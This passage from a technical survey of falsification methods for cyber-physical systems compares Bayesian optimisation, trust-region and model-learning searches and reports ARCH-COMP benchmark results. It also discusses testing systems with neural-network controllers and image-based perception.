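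Suppose the search divides a throttle control point's range into four equal bins, each with probability 25%. It simulates 100 inputs and keeps the ten with the lowest scores. Six of these have the throttle in the top bin, three in the bin below, one in the next and none in the lowest. If the search used these shares (60%, 30%, 10% and 0%) as its new probabilities, it would never try the lowest bin again. A common remedy is to average them with the old probabilities, which gives 42.5%, 27.5%, 17.5% and 12.5%.

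The calculation between batches takes little compute, and the simulations within a batch can run in parallel. But the distribution changes only once per batch, so the method suits budgets of at least several hundred simulations. The distribution can also narrow too early around a region that scores well but contains no violation.

If each control point has its own independent distribution, the method cannot represent a pattern such as "high then low, or low then high". Both values become likely at both times, so half of the draws are high–high or low–low. CMA-ES, a related method, uses a normal distribution that records correlations between the control points' values. ForeSee, one of the competition tools, uses CMA-ES as its optimiser because its developers found that it outperformed the alternatives they had tried.

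### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is meant for simulations that take a lot of computing time. It does extra computation between runs to choose the next input well. In each step, it fits a surrogate model to all the inputs tried so far and their scores, uses the model to find the most useful next input, runs the simulation on it and adds the result to the data.

The surrogate is normally a Gaussian process. For any untried input x it predicts a mean μ(x), the best guess of the score, and a standard deviation σ(x), which expresses how uncertain that guess is. The predictions rest on a function k(x, x′) that says how similar the scores at two inputs should be, and which shrinks as the inputs move apart. If y holds the scores so far, m is the average score expected before seeing any data, K holds the similarities between all pairs of tried inputs, and k(x) holds the similarities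 between x and each tried input, then:

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Near a tried input, the mean is close to the observed score and the uncertainty is small. Far from all tried inputs, the mean returns to m and the uncertainty returns to its original size.

An acquisition function turns the two predictions into one number that ranks the candidates. The best-known is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new score would fall below the lowest score so far, f*, counting a failure to improve as zero:

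EI(x) = (f* − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) n(z), with z = (f* − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and n(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The value is larger where the predicted score is lower or the prediction is less certain, so the search covers both promising and unexplored regions.

To illustrate one step with invented numbers, suppose the only input is a constant throttle between 0 and 100. A throttle of 20 scored 12 and a throttle of 60 scored 4, so f* = 4. Let m be 8 and let the similarity be 16 exp(−(x − x′)² / 800). With these choices, scores typically vary by about 4 around the average, and the scores of inputs more than about 40 apart are only weakly correlated.

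A throttle of 80 has a similarity of 0.18 to the first input and 9.70 to the second. The product K⁻¹(y − m) is (0.289, −0.289), so the predicted mean is 8 + 0.289 × 0.18 − 0.289 × 9.70 = 5.2. The second formula gives a standard deviation of 3.2. Then z is −0.39 and the expected improvement is −1.25 × 0.347 + 3.17 × 0.369 = 0.74.

The table compares this candidate with two others. It also shows two acquisition functions that Ramezani and colleagues tested. The first is the lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of σ from μ (0.45σ at this stage under their formula), and the search selects the candidate with the lowest result. The second is the modelled probability that the score is below zero.

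| Throttle | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Lower confidence bound | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.68 | 3.3 | 1.3% |
| 80 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.74 | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 0.43 | 5.6 | 3.1% |

Expected improvement selects a throttle of 80, even though the model predicts a worse score there than the 4 already achieved, because the prediction is uncertain enough that the actual score could be much lower. The probability of violation also selects 80, while the lower confidence bound selects 70. If the simulator returns 1.5 at the chosen throttle, 1.5 becomes the new f*, and the search refits the model with three data points.

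Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process has trouble with falsification problems for three reasons. The time to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so doubling that number makes the fit about eight times slower. In many dimensions, a few hundred points leave most of the space empty and the uncertainty is largest at the edges, so the search runs most of its simulations there. The model also assumes that nearby inputs have similar scores, so it fits poorly when the score jumps or stays constant over large regions.

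### Local surrogates and prior knowledge

Ramezani and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, TuRBO, fits its Gaussian process only inside a trust region, a box around the best input so far. The box doubles in size after repeated improvements and halves after repeated failures to improve. When it becomes too small, the search discards it and starts again with a new one. Keeping the model local stops the search from favouring the edges of the input space.

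The second is πBO, which lets a tester state in advance where violations are likely. It multiplies the acquisition function by a prior π(x) raised to the power β*/j, where j is the current step number and β* reflects the tester's confidence in the prior. As j grows, the exponent approaches zero and the prior loses its influence, so a wrong guess delays the search but does not permanently misdirect it. In the experiments, the prior gave more weight to the ends of each input range than to the middle.

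The researchers compared TuRBO and πBO with plain Bayesian optimisation, the corner-and-random variant, and line search. Line search draws random lines through the search space and optimises along them without fitting a model. They repeated each search 20 times with up to 1,000 simulations, and started the Bayesian methods with two random samples per dimension. The table gives falsification rates for some of their problems, with TuRBO using the lower confidence bound.

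| Requirement | Dimensions | Corners and random | Line search | Plain Bayesian | πBO | TuRBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic function that fails near one corner | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| F-16 must not hit the ground | 3 | 5% | 65% | 25% | 60% | 70% |
| Transmission, gear sequence | 10 | 30% | 25% | 0% | 35% | 25% |
| Transmission, AT′6 with T = 10 | 10 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
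| Magnet controller, free signal | 12 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 35% | 10% |
| Transmission, AT8 in the fixed format | 40 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gap between the last two of five cars | 40 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The location of the violations explains much of this. For the synthetic function and the magnet, they lie at or near the ends of the input ranges. Plain Bayesian optimisation samples there because its uncertainty is largest in those regions, while TuRBO samples within a box around good points in the interior and rarely reaches a corner. On the transmission and the cars with 40 dimensions, the violations are elsewhere and TuRBO does better.

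On the 11 problems that the researchers class as hard, TuRBO with the lower confidence bound had an average falsification rate of 80%, compared with 65% for line search, 38% for πBO and 16% for plain Bayesian optimisation. They classed a problem as hard if the corner-and-random variant did badly on it, which biases the comparison against methods that favour corners. On three 40-dimensional transmission requirements, line search needed an average of 75 to 127 simulations, compared with 225 to 300 for TuRBO, so a search can succeed in many dimensions without fitting a model.

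For the cars, TuRBO's success depended heavily on the acquisition function. It succeeded in 95% of searches with the lower confidence bound, in 60% when it maximised the probability of a score below −1, and in none when it maximised the probability of a score below 0. A target of −1 suited this problem because the lowest achievable score was slightly below −1, but a tester rarely knows that minimum beforehand.

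None of the methods did well on the gear-sequence requirement, which the system violates only if it is in particular gears during five time windows. Because a gear either matches or doesn't, the score has only two possible values, one when the requirement holds and another when it fails. Every simulation before the first violation therefore returns the same score, which gives a surrogate model no information to guide the search. The best result was 45%, from two other versions of TuRBO, one of which uses Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a random function consistent with the model and tests the input where that function is lowest, so the search keeps some randomness when the data are uninformative.

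πBO would probably do worse on an unfamiliar system than these results suggest, because the researchers chose its prior after seeing in earlier experiments that many benchmarks fail at the extremes. Even with this advantage, it helped only in small search spaces. On one of the 40-dimensional transmission requirements, where the prior was wrong, it succeeded in one of 20 searches.

### Alternating searches and trained generators

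SOAR, short for stochastic optimisation with adaptive restarts, combines a global and a local Bayesian search. It fits a Gaussian process to the whole search space and chooses a starting point by a form of expected improvement. It then searches around that point using a separate local model and a trust region. When the local search stops making progress, SOAR adds the results to the global model and uses it to choose the next starting point.

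Restarts therefore use all the results so far, whereas a random restart may return to an area already exhausted. However, the global and local searches share the simulation budget. Stopping the local search too late wastes simulations on a minimum above zero, and stopping it too early can miss a violation it was about to reach. The global model also still takes cubic time and works poorly in many dimensions.

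OGAN, an online generative adversarial network, trains two neural networks during the campaign. The discriminator learns to predict a test's robustness from its input. The generator learns to turn random numbers into tests for which the discriminator predicts low robustness. The method starts with a batch of random simulations as training data. It then generates many candidate tests, runs the one with the lowest predicted robustness, adds the result to the data and retrains both networks.

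Once trained, a generator can produce new tests with very little computation. Neural networks also avoid the cubic growth in fitting time, but they need training in every round and have no built-in measure of uncertainty like σ(x). With little data, the discriminator's predictions can be poor, and the generator may then produce near-copies of one test. Mixing random draws into the search reduces this risk.

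Two tools new to the 2026 competition use trained networks to choose inputs. Khandait and colleagues describe GLLMPro, which sends a large language model the requirement, the input ranges and the scores of earlier tests, and asks it for up to eight new tests at a time. GLLMPro discards duplicates and illegal inputs before simulating. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent that sets the input step by step while the system runs. The reward at each step reflects how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, so the agent gets feedback during a simulation instead of one score at the end. With at most 100 simulations per search, CRLFal found a violation of the 120 km/h speed limit in all ten searches, after a median of 24 simulations.

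### Searching a model of the system

The surrogates described so far predict a score. Other tools, such as the 2026 method with neural ODEs described earlier, search a learned approximation of the system itself for violations and check each one they find on the original system.

ARIsTEO is intended for systems whose simulations take hours. In the competition, it ran the original model once and fitted a simple equation that predicts the next output from the two latest outputs and recent inputs. S-TaLiRo then searched this equation, which is quick to simulate, for an input that violates the specification, and ARIsTEO tested that input on the original model. If the original model did not violate the specification, ARIsTEO used the new data to improve the equation. The approach depends on the form of the equation, and a linear one can miss behaviour such as abrupt gear changes.

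FReaK converts the system's variables into a larger set whose behaviour is approximately linear. It can then calculate which states the approximate system can reach and solve directly for the run with the lowest robustness, instead of searching by trial and error. FReaK simulates that run's input on the original system and refits the approximation if the requirement holds. The calculation between simulations is heavy and requires encoding the whole requirement as solver constraints.

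FlexiFal has two search methods. One trains a neural network to imitate the system, then applies attack algorithms developed for neural networks to find a candidate violation. The other, which the team used in the competition, fits a decision tree that predicts robustness from the input. The tree divides the input space by rules such as "throttle above 70 in the first segment". FlexiFal selects a region where the tree predicts negative robustness, or the region with the lowest prediction if none is negative, and runs new tests there. An engineer can also use the rules to see which inputs seem to cause the failure.

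A search can also explore without robustness. Abbas and colleagues mention methods that aim to cover the system's state space, mostly by growing rapidly exploring random trees. Such a method picks a random target state, finds the closest state reached so far and simulates a short step from there towards the target. Over time the tree spreads into unvisited areas. Because the search doesn't use the requirement's score, a flat score does no harm, but the search also uses simulations on areas unrelated to the requirement. The simulator must be able to resume from a saved state, which not every black-box model allows.

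### Results from the competition

The table shows the 2025 competition's results for single requirements under the fixed input format, with the usual nominal limit of 1,500 simulations per search. Each entry gives the number of successful searches out of ten and, in brackets, the median number of simulations in those searches. A dash means the tool has no result. ATheNA uses simulated annealing with extra guidance from an engineer, ForeSee chooses which part of the formula to pursue before applying CMA-ES, and ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation run through PSY-TaLiRo.

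| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FlexiFal | ForeSee | FReaK | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (13) | 10 (12) | 10 (77) | 10 (60) | 7 (55) | 10 (2) | 10 (10) |
| Gap between last two cars at most 40 | 10 (9) | 10 (6) | 10 (42) | 10 (180) | 10 (18) | 10 (2) | 10 (10) |
| Magnet settles near its reference | 10 (158) | 10 (89) | 10 (46) | – | 10 (117) | 10 (25) | 10 (83) |
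| Vehicle speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 5 (381) | 10 (3) | 5 (1,226) |
| Gap between last two cars regularly reaches 8 for 5 s | 0 | 0 | 1 (561) | – | 7 (532) | 10 (1,201) | 1 |

(The median for ConBO-LS in the last row is missing because the published mean and median disagree, which is impossible for a single success.)

On the two easiest requirements, random sampling was as fast as most tools and faster than several. Their results differ more on the speed limit of 120. Breaking that limit probably takes nearly full throttle and no braking for most of the 20 seconds, and random sampling almost never draws that combination. FReaK needed a median of three simulations to break it, perhaps because even a rough model of the car shows that more throttle means more speed.

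FReaK also did best on the steam condenser in 2025. Under the free input rule, it broke the pressure requirement in all ten searches, after a median of 29 simulations, while no other tool that year found a violation. FReaK did not take part in 2026. Its advantage was smaller on the last requirement in the table, where it needed over 1,000 simulations. TuRBO, which was not in the competition, broke the same requirement in 95% of Ramezani and colleagues' searches, after an average of 717 simulations.

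The competition does not establish which search algorithm is best, and the organisers declined to name a winner. The teams chose their own settings, and some used knowledge that someone testing a new system would not have. The ATheNA team reverse-engineered each model to write a guidance function for every requirement, then combined it with the robustness in a weighted average. For the requirement that the transmission stay in first gear after shifting into it, the robustness had a weight of zero, and the guidance steered the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50%. Good guidance does not always help. For the speed limit, the function pushed the throttle up and the brake down, but all ten searches failed.

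The FlexiFal team chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error, aiming for the smallest one that still led to a violation. The published counts probably exclude the simulations run to find that size.

The simulation budgets also differed. ConBO-LS had 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, because its team was testing a method for conjunctions. Its medians are therefore not comparable with those of tools that tried to falsify one requirement at a time. FlexiFal averaged 4,250 simulations on one synthetic benchmark, far above the nominal limit. The medians also leave out failed searches, which makes a tool that either succeeds quickly or fails look better than it is.

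Small differences in the table mean little, because a tool that succeeds in 75% of its searches over the long run still has a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten. Larger differences may come from the configuration. One requirement limits vehicle speed to 65 over 20 seconds if engine speed stays below 3,000. For this requirement, ARIsTEO succeeded in all ten searches under the free rule in 2025 and in none in 2026, although the two reports describe the same settings. A change that large is very unlikely to be chance, so something unreported probably changed.

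The tables report the number of simulations, not the time taken. The time a tool such as FReaK spends on optimisation hardly matters if a simulation takes an hour, but if it takes a tenth of a second, random sampling can run thousands of simulations while FReaK solves one optimisation problem.

### A rule of choice

A sensible campaign starts with random sampling and some corners of the input space, using perhaps a tenth of the budget. This finds the easy violations, provides the initial data that Bayesian methods need, and shows how the score behaves. Abbas and colleagues recommend a similar order over the life of a design: random sampling while errors are plentiful, guided search as the design matures, and formal analysis at the end where the tools can handle the system.

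If the first runs find no violation, the time each simulation takes narrows the choice of method. When it takes a second or less, thousands of runs are practical, and annealing with restarts, CMA-ES or the cross-entropy method is good enough. Bayesian optimisation is less suitable here because fitting its Gaussian process could take longer than the simulations it saves. When a simulation takes minutes, a limit of a few hundred runs justifies Bayesian optimisation. When it takes hours, a tool that learns an approximation of the system, such as ARIsTEO or FReaK, can do most of its searching on that approximation.

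For Bayesian methods, the choice next depends on the number of dimensions. Ramezani and colleagues put the limit for a standard global search at about ten. Above that, TuRBO or line search is the better starting point, unless the lowest scores in early runs occur at the ends of the input ranges.

If the location of the violations is unknown, it makes sense to divide the simulation budget between a global and a local method. In Ramezani and colleagues' two main tables, plain Bayesian optimisation (global) and TuRBO with the lower confidence bound (local) each had a falsification rate of at least 95% on 13 of the 24 problems. Only six of those problems were the same, so at least one of the two methods reached that rate on 20 of the 24. Each method had the full 1,000 simulations, so splitting that budget between them would achieve somewhat less.

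The shape of the score can matter more than all of these considerations. If the early simulations return only a few distinct scores, as with the gear sequence, a more elaborate model of the score will not help. The tester should then stay with random sampling or a tree that explores the state space, or switch to a score that changes gradually, such as the distance between the vehicle speed and the speed at which the gear would shift.

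## What changes when part of the system is a neural network

In most of the systems discussed here, the neural network either controls the system or perceives its surroundings. A network used as the controller receives a few numbers, such as a magnet's current and target positions, and the search has as many dimensions as it would with a hand-written controller. A perception network receives camera images or lidar point clouds, which are sets of distance measurements from a laser scanner. There are far too many possible images to search directly, so researchers have had to use indirect methods.

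### A network as the controller

A trained network is normally deterministic, as black-box falsification requires, because each layer applies fixed weights and constants and a simple function such as tanh to its inputs. A recurrent network also has a memory, but the simulator can reset it before every run. A tester can therefore keep the same control points, formula and optimiser, and needs to fix the random seed only if the network picks its actions at random.

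However, the robustness score may change more abruptly. For example, a neuron in a controller might compute tanh(200(u − 0.5)) from an input u and set a valve between −1 (closed) and 1 (open). At u = 0.49 the output is −0.96, and at u = 0.51 it is 0.96. A change of 0.02 in the input moves the valve from almost closed to almost open, and the robustness can change just as steeply. A surrogate model with data only on either side of this band can't predict where the change happens. Hand-written controllers have switching points too, such as the speeds at which a transmission changes gear, but engineers can look those up in the code. In a network, these points depend on thousands of weights together.

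A network's behaviour also depends on its training data. Engineers often train a network to imitate an existing controller, but training corrects the imitation only on the examples it includes. If a search drives the system into a state unlike any of those examples, training has not constrained the network's output there. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) name poor performance outside the training distribution as a well-known weakness of learned robot policies, along with vulnerability to adversarial inputs (small changes chosen to cause an error) and a lack of interpretability. Recording whether each violation lies inside or outside the range of the training data is useful because a violation outside it suggests collecting more data, whereas one inside it suggests a problem with the network or its training.

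### The magnet and the condenser

The magnet's main requirement in ARCH-COMP, NN, is about settling:

□[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > 0.005 + β|Ref| → ◇[0,2] □[0,1] |Pos − Ref| < 0.005 + β|Ref| ), with β = 0.03

For a reference position of 2, the tolerance is 0.065. Whenever the magnet is further than that from its reference, it must return to within the tolerance in at most two seconds and stay there for one second.

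Even random sampling reliably finds violations of this requirement, so a neural controller does not by itself make falsification hard. The competition also has a variant with β = 0.04, which widens the tolerance at a reference of 2 from 0.065 to 0.085. The table gives Khandait and colleagues' 2025 results under the free input rule, as the number of successful searches out of ten, with the median number of simulations in brackets.

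| Tool | β = 0.03 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | 4 (49) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (255) | 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 (117) | 8 (230) |
| FReaK | 10 (2) | 10 (33) |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (236) | 0 |

Every signal that violates the looser requirement also violates the stricter one, so the drop suggests that most violations at β = 0.03 are by a small margin. Three of the five tools never found a violation of the looser requirement. According to Khandait and colleagues, GLLMPro, which uses a large language model to generate new tests, found one in all ten searches under the fixed format in 2026, after a median of 160 simulations. ForeSee succeeded in five of ten searches under the same format that year.

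The steam condenser, SC, has been much harder. Of the tools in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, only FReaK falsified its requirement, and only under the free rule. A recurrent network with six internal states controls a plant with five, and the search can only vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01. In 2025, ATheNA's guidance function favoured signals with a large difference between the highest and lowest steam flow from second 29.5 onwards, but all ten searches failed. A single jump can produce such a difference, whereas the pulses that Breach used in 2021 switch repeatedly.

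Part-X also estimates how much of the input space violates a requirement. Under the fixed format, its upper bound on that share was 0.0027% at 95% confidence. If the true share were that high, 1,500 random simulations would have only a 4% chance of finding a violation.

In 2025 the organisers added five synthetic benchmarks in which the whole simulated system is a network built from recurrent cells. One of these, SB2, requires that at every moment in the first 18 seconds the output either is above 90 or drops below 50 within the next six seconds. No participating tool has reported a violation in either year.

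### Following gradients through the loop

The condenser benchmark comes from *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018), which uses more than the score. It also uses linearisations of the model, which tools such as Simulink can compute. A linearisation approximates the model near a given state by x′ = Ax + Bw, where x contains the states of the plant and the network, and w is the input signal. The matrix A describes how the current state affects its own rate of change, and B describes how the input affects that rate. Because the model includes the whole closed loop, A also contains the network's local slopes.

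The method improves one input signal step by step:

1. Simulate the signal and compute its robustness. S-TaLiRo also returns the critical time t\*, the moment that determines the score, and the critical point z\*, the nearest point where the deciding predicate would change its truth value.
2. Linearise the system at a series of times up to t\* and interpolate between the resulting matrices.
3. Work backwards from t\* to calculate how a small push at each earlier moment would change the distance to z\*.
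4. Change the signal at every moment in the direction that reduces this distance, cut off any values outside the permitted range, and simulate again.
5. If the score has dropped, continue from the new signal with a larger step. Otherwise, return to the old signal and try a smaller step.

The backward calculation uses a vector λ(t), known in optimal control as the co-state:

λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − z\*, and λ′ = −A(t)ᵀ λ

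Each step changes the input by −h B(t)ᵀ λ(t) and the initial state by −h λ(0), where h is the step size. The requirement does not depend on the network's own states, so their entries in λ are zero at time t\*.

An invented system has one state, x′ = −0.4x + n(x) + w, and the network's output n(x) is close to −0.6x. This gives x′ = −x + w, so A = −1 and B = 1. The requirement is that x stays below 1 for two seconds. With x(0) = 0 and a constant input of 0.5, x rises to 0.43, so the robustness is 0.57, the critical time is 2 and the critical point is 1. Then λ(2) = −0.57, and solving backwards in time gives λ(t) = −0.57e^(t−2). With h = 1, the input should rise by 0.57 at the end but only by 0.08 at the start, because the effect of an early change fades. The new input raises x to 0.71, so a single step roughly halves the robustness, to 0.29.

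Gradient descent finds only a local minimum. On the condenser, Yaghoubi and Fainekos started it from constant steam flows of 3.99, 4 and 4.01. The scores fell from 0.24, 0.21 and 0.17 to about 0.0003 or less, but none went below zero. They therefore combined gradient descent with a global search, which was either random sampling or simulated annealing. They switched to gradient descent after 50 consecutive samples without a lower score for random sampling, and after 30 for simulated annealing. They ran each method 50 times, for at most 60 seconds per search.

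| Method | Searches with a violation | Average lowest robustness | Average simulations | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 0.0843 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 0.0503 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with descent | 50 of 50 | −0.0018 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Annealing with descent | 50 of 50 | −0.0016 | 62 | 13.1 s |

Linearising increases the time per simulation to about 0.2 seconds for the combined methods, compared with 0.1 for the others, but this hardly matters because they need so few simulations.

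However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the gradient, because descent can change the steam flow at every moment, while S-TaLiRo's random sampling and annealing only set the flow's control points. Breach later found a violation of the same requirement using pulses and no gradients. Part of the gain probably came from the wider choice of signals.

The violations are also very small. In a second system from the same study, with a five-layer feedforward controller, the descent stopped at a score of −0.00000077. A score that close to zero could result from numerical error, so a tester should repeat the run with a smaller integration step before treating it as a fault.

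The method needs smooth activation functions such as tanh. It does not cover networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which are not smooth at zero, although Yaghoubi and Fainekos thought it could be extended to them. They report that the method scales well to larger networks. Adding layers without memory increases the linearisation time only proportionally, but the matrices grow with the square of the number of recurrent states.

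None of the tools in the 2025 and 2026 competitions use gradient descent of this kind. FReaK also uses linear approximations, but it learns them from simulations, so it doesn't need access to the model.

### When the network reads images

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) considers an automatic emergency braking system. A camera films the road, a neural network checks the picture for an obstacle, and a controller brakes if the network detects one. The car must always stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible pictures, almost all of which look like noise.

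Their solution is to search the system and the classifier separately, then combine the results. They first replace the classifier with a perfect one, which is easy in a simulator because the simulator holds the true position of every object. The remaining inputs are the car's initial speed and its distance from the obstacle. A temporal logic falsifier, in their case Breach, estimates the set U⁺ of inputs for which the car meets the requirement. They then repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong, which gives the set U⁻. The region of uncertainty contains the inputs for which the classifier's answer matters:

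U_rou = U⁺ \ U⁻

These are the inputs for which the car complies with the perfect classifier but not with the one that is always wrong.

In an invented example, a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle in a four-second simulation. It brakes at 8 metres per second squared from the moment the classifier reports the obstacle until it stops, which takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. With a perfect classifier, the car brakes immediately and keeps the required 5-metre gap if it starts at least 30 metres away. With a classifier that is always wrong, it never brakes and covers 80 metres, so it must start at least 85 metres away to keep that gap. The region of uncertainty at this speed therefore runs from 30 to 85 metres. Below 30 metres the car fails even with perfect perception, so either the braking design is at fault or the starting point is unreasonable.

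The classifier search now only needs pictures of obstacles 30 to 85 metres away, and at the shorter distances the car reaches during a run. Suppose it finds that in dim light the network misses obstacles from 60 to 70 metres and from 28 to 45 metres. The last step is to test these errors in the full system with the real classifier. A car that starts at 70 metres doesn't brake until 60 metres and stops 35 metres from the obstacle, so the error is harmless. A car that starts at 45 metres doesn't brake until 28 metres and stops 3 metres away. Its robustness is 3 − 5 = −2, so the system has violated its requirement.

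If none of the errors leads to a violation, the method updates the region and searches the classifier again. Every violation it reports comes from the full system, so the idealised classifiers cannot cause false alarms. They can cause missed violations, though, because an always-wrong classifier isn't necessarily the worst case. An intermittent error might make a controller oscillate when a constant error would not, and the inputs where this happens could lie outside the region. Dreossi and colleagues also allow a slower version that avoids this problem by searching all of U⁺ without the always-wrong classifier.

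Both methods are called "gray-box", a term researchers use loosely, but they have little else in common. Yaghoubi and Fainekos use it to mean that linearisations are available, while Dreossi and colleagues mean that the tester knows something about the network inside the system. In *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021), it means that the physical process is known and the controller is not. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises the gradient study for not comparing its method with the compositional one.

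### Searching the classifier

The region of uncertainty limits which pictures matter, but there are still too many to test. Dreossi and colleagues describe each picture by three numbers from 0 to 1, which give the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A program turns each triple into a picture by placing a car on a photograph of a desert road. Since the program put the car there, the tester knows the right answer is "car" and doesn't have to label pictures by hand.

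The algorithm then builds an approximation of the classifier over these three numbers that takes little compute to evaluate. It picks some triples, runs the network on the corresponding pictures and interpolates between the outputs. It compares the interpolation with the network on new triples and adds samples until the two differ rarely enough.

They choose the triples with low-discrepancy sequences, which fill a space more evenly than random draws. The first coordinates of the Halton sequence, for example, come from writing 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in base 2, reversing the digits and putting them after the binary point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on. Each further dimension uses a different prime base.

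Dreossi and colleagues tried this on AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers from the 2010s, with 1,000 pictures each. AlexNet missed more cars than Inception-v3. It tended to recognise a car in the left or right lane but not one in the middle of the road, which suggests that its training data had too few pictures of cars there. Inception-v3 missed one car on the left of the picture, very close to the camera, although it recognised the cars in similar pictures.

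A miss like that is hard to find by interpolation. The approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 8.7% of 300 random test pictures and with Inception-v3 on 17.3%, so Inception-v3, the more accurate network, was harder to approximate. These results are weak evidence about current perception systems, but the method only needs to query the classifier, so it works the same way with a newer one.

### Searching scenes in a driving simulator

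Pasting cars onto photographs gives only a few ways to vary a picture. A driving simulator can generate the camera image or point cloud from a full description of the scene, which the search can vary.

Sim-ATAV, an add-on to S-TaLiRo, tests driving systems that contain neural networks. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) introduces the framework and argues that most earlier work tested the networks alone, without the car that reacts to their output. Sim-ATAV combines falsification, which suits quantities such as speed, with covering arrays, which suit choices such as colour. A covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two options (or three or more, depending on the strength chosen). Suppose a scene has a light or dark car, a wet or dry road, and a pedestrian or none. There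 are eight possible scenes, but four are enough to include every pair of values.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) contrasts searching over scene descriptions with adversarial methods that change an image's pixels until the network makes a mistake. Those pixel changes may never occur on a road. A scene description always corresponds to something the simulator can display, but the result may not look like a real street. If the network fails only because the simulator draws pedestrians badly, the violation does occur in simulation but is irrelevant to the real car.

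VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, also searches scenes. Testers can describe them in Scenic, a programming language for probability distributions over scenes. A Scenic program might place a parked car somewhere along the kerb at an angle between 10 and 20 degrees. VerifAI samples concrete scenes from the program, runs them in a simulator and can use the scores to choose the next scenes. The distribution limits the campaign just as the range of a control point does. If no program puts a cyclist on the road, the search will not find a failure that involves one.

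### Why "classify correctly" is hard to score

All of these methods place the requirement on the car's behaviour. Requiring the network to classify every picture correctly would take a formal definition of correctness, and Dreossi and colleagues note that there is no agreed one for such a network. No one has a formula that takes 1.8 million pixel values and returns a positive number exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian, and if one existed, the car could use it instead of the network.

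A tester can avoid this problem in a simulator, which provides the true label. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* gives the example of a requirement that the perception system should correctly classify a road user within one second of the road user becoming visible to the lidar sensor. The requirement refers to the scene and the network's output, so it doesn't need to define what a pedestrian looks like.

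But its robustness gives an optimiser as little guidance as with the gear sequence. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and visibility is coded in the same way, every run scores either 1 or −1. The tester can replace the label with the network's confidence in the correct class, which changes gradually. This confidence does not necessarily measure a distance, though, and networks can be very confident in wrong answers.

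Placing the requirement on the whole system avoids both problems. The gap between the car and the obstacle is clearly defined, and the requirement's margin is in metres. Errors that have no consequences, like the missed obstacle at 70 metres in the example above, don't violate it. A system requirement is the right choice if the campaign is meant to find out whether this car, with these brakes, can hit something in these scenes.

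Judging the network alone is not enough, because the effect of a perception error depends on the car's speed and braking. A run can comply despite an error if the car is slow or its brakes are strong. If engineers later raise the speed limit or fit the network to a heavier vehicle, the same error can cause a crash, and the earlier passes would not reveal that risk. In the example, a heavier car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it does not detect an obstacle until 44 metres, it stops 4 metres away and violates the requirement, while the original car would have stopped 19 metres away.

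A system with bad perception can also satisfy a single system requirement. If the network reports an obstacle in every image, the car never moves and so meets a requirement to keep its distance. To rule this out, the tester has to add requirements that the car make progress, not brake without cause and perhaps detect pedestrians in time. A sensible specification for a system with learned perception therefore tends to have several parts.

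### After retraining

Engineers often retrain networks, sometimes in response to violations found in a test campaign. Yaghoubi and Fainekos planned to add the inputs that caused violations to the training data. Each retraining produces a different system, so a tester has to decide which earlier results still apply.

Strictly speaking, the old simulations aren't evidence about the new network's behaviour, because the new network did not produce them. Even a run that passed with a large margin is sure to pass again only if the system's new output stays within that margin of the old one. The only general way to check this is to simulate the same input again, which gives the new score directly. A bound on how much the network's weights or outputs changed isn't enough by itself, because feedback can turn a small change in a command into a large change in the trajectory.

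Inputs that caused violations with the old network are still useful for testing the new one. Running 50 of them takes 50 simulations and shows whether the known faults are gone. If the engineers trained the new network on those inputs, however, a pass is weak evidence about similar inputs, since the network may have learned the right response only for these cases. A better check is to keep some violations out of the training data and run a new search around the ones used for training.

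After the network is retrained, a search that found no violation has to be repeated. Suppose 1,500 random simulations of the old network produced no violation. That would have been unlikely if more than 0.2% of the inputs violated the requirement, but retraining can create a new failure region that those simulations couldn't have revealed. Scores from the old network can still help choose where to search first. For example, πBO can use the old failure regions as a prior, whose influence fades as the search continues.

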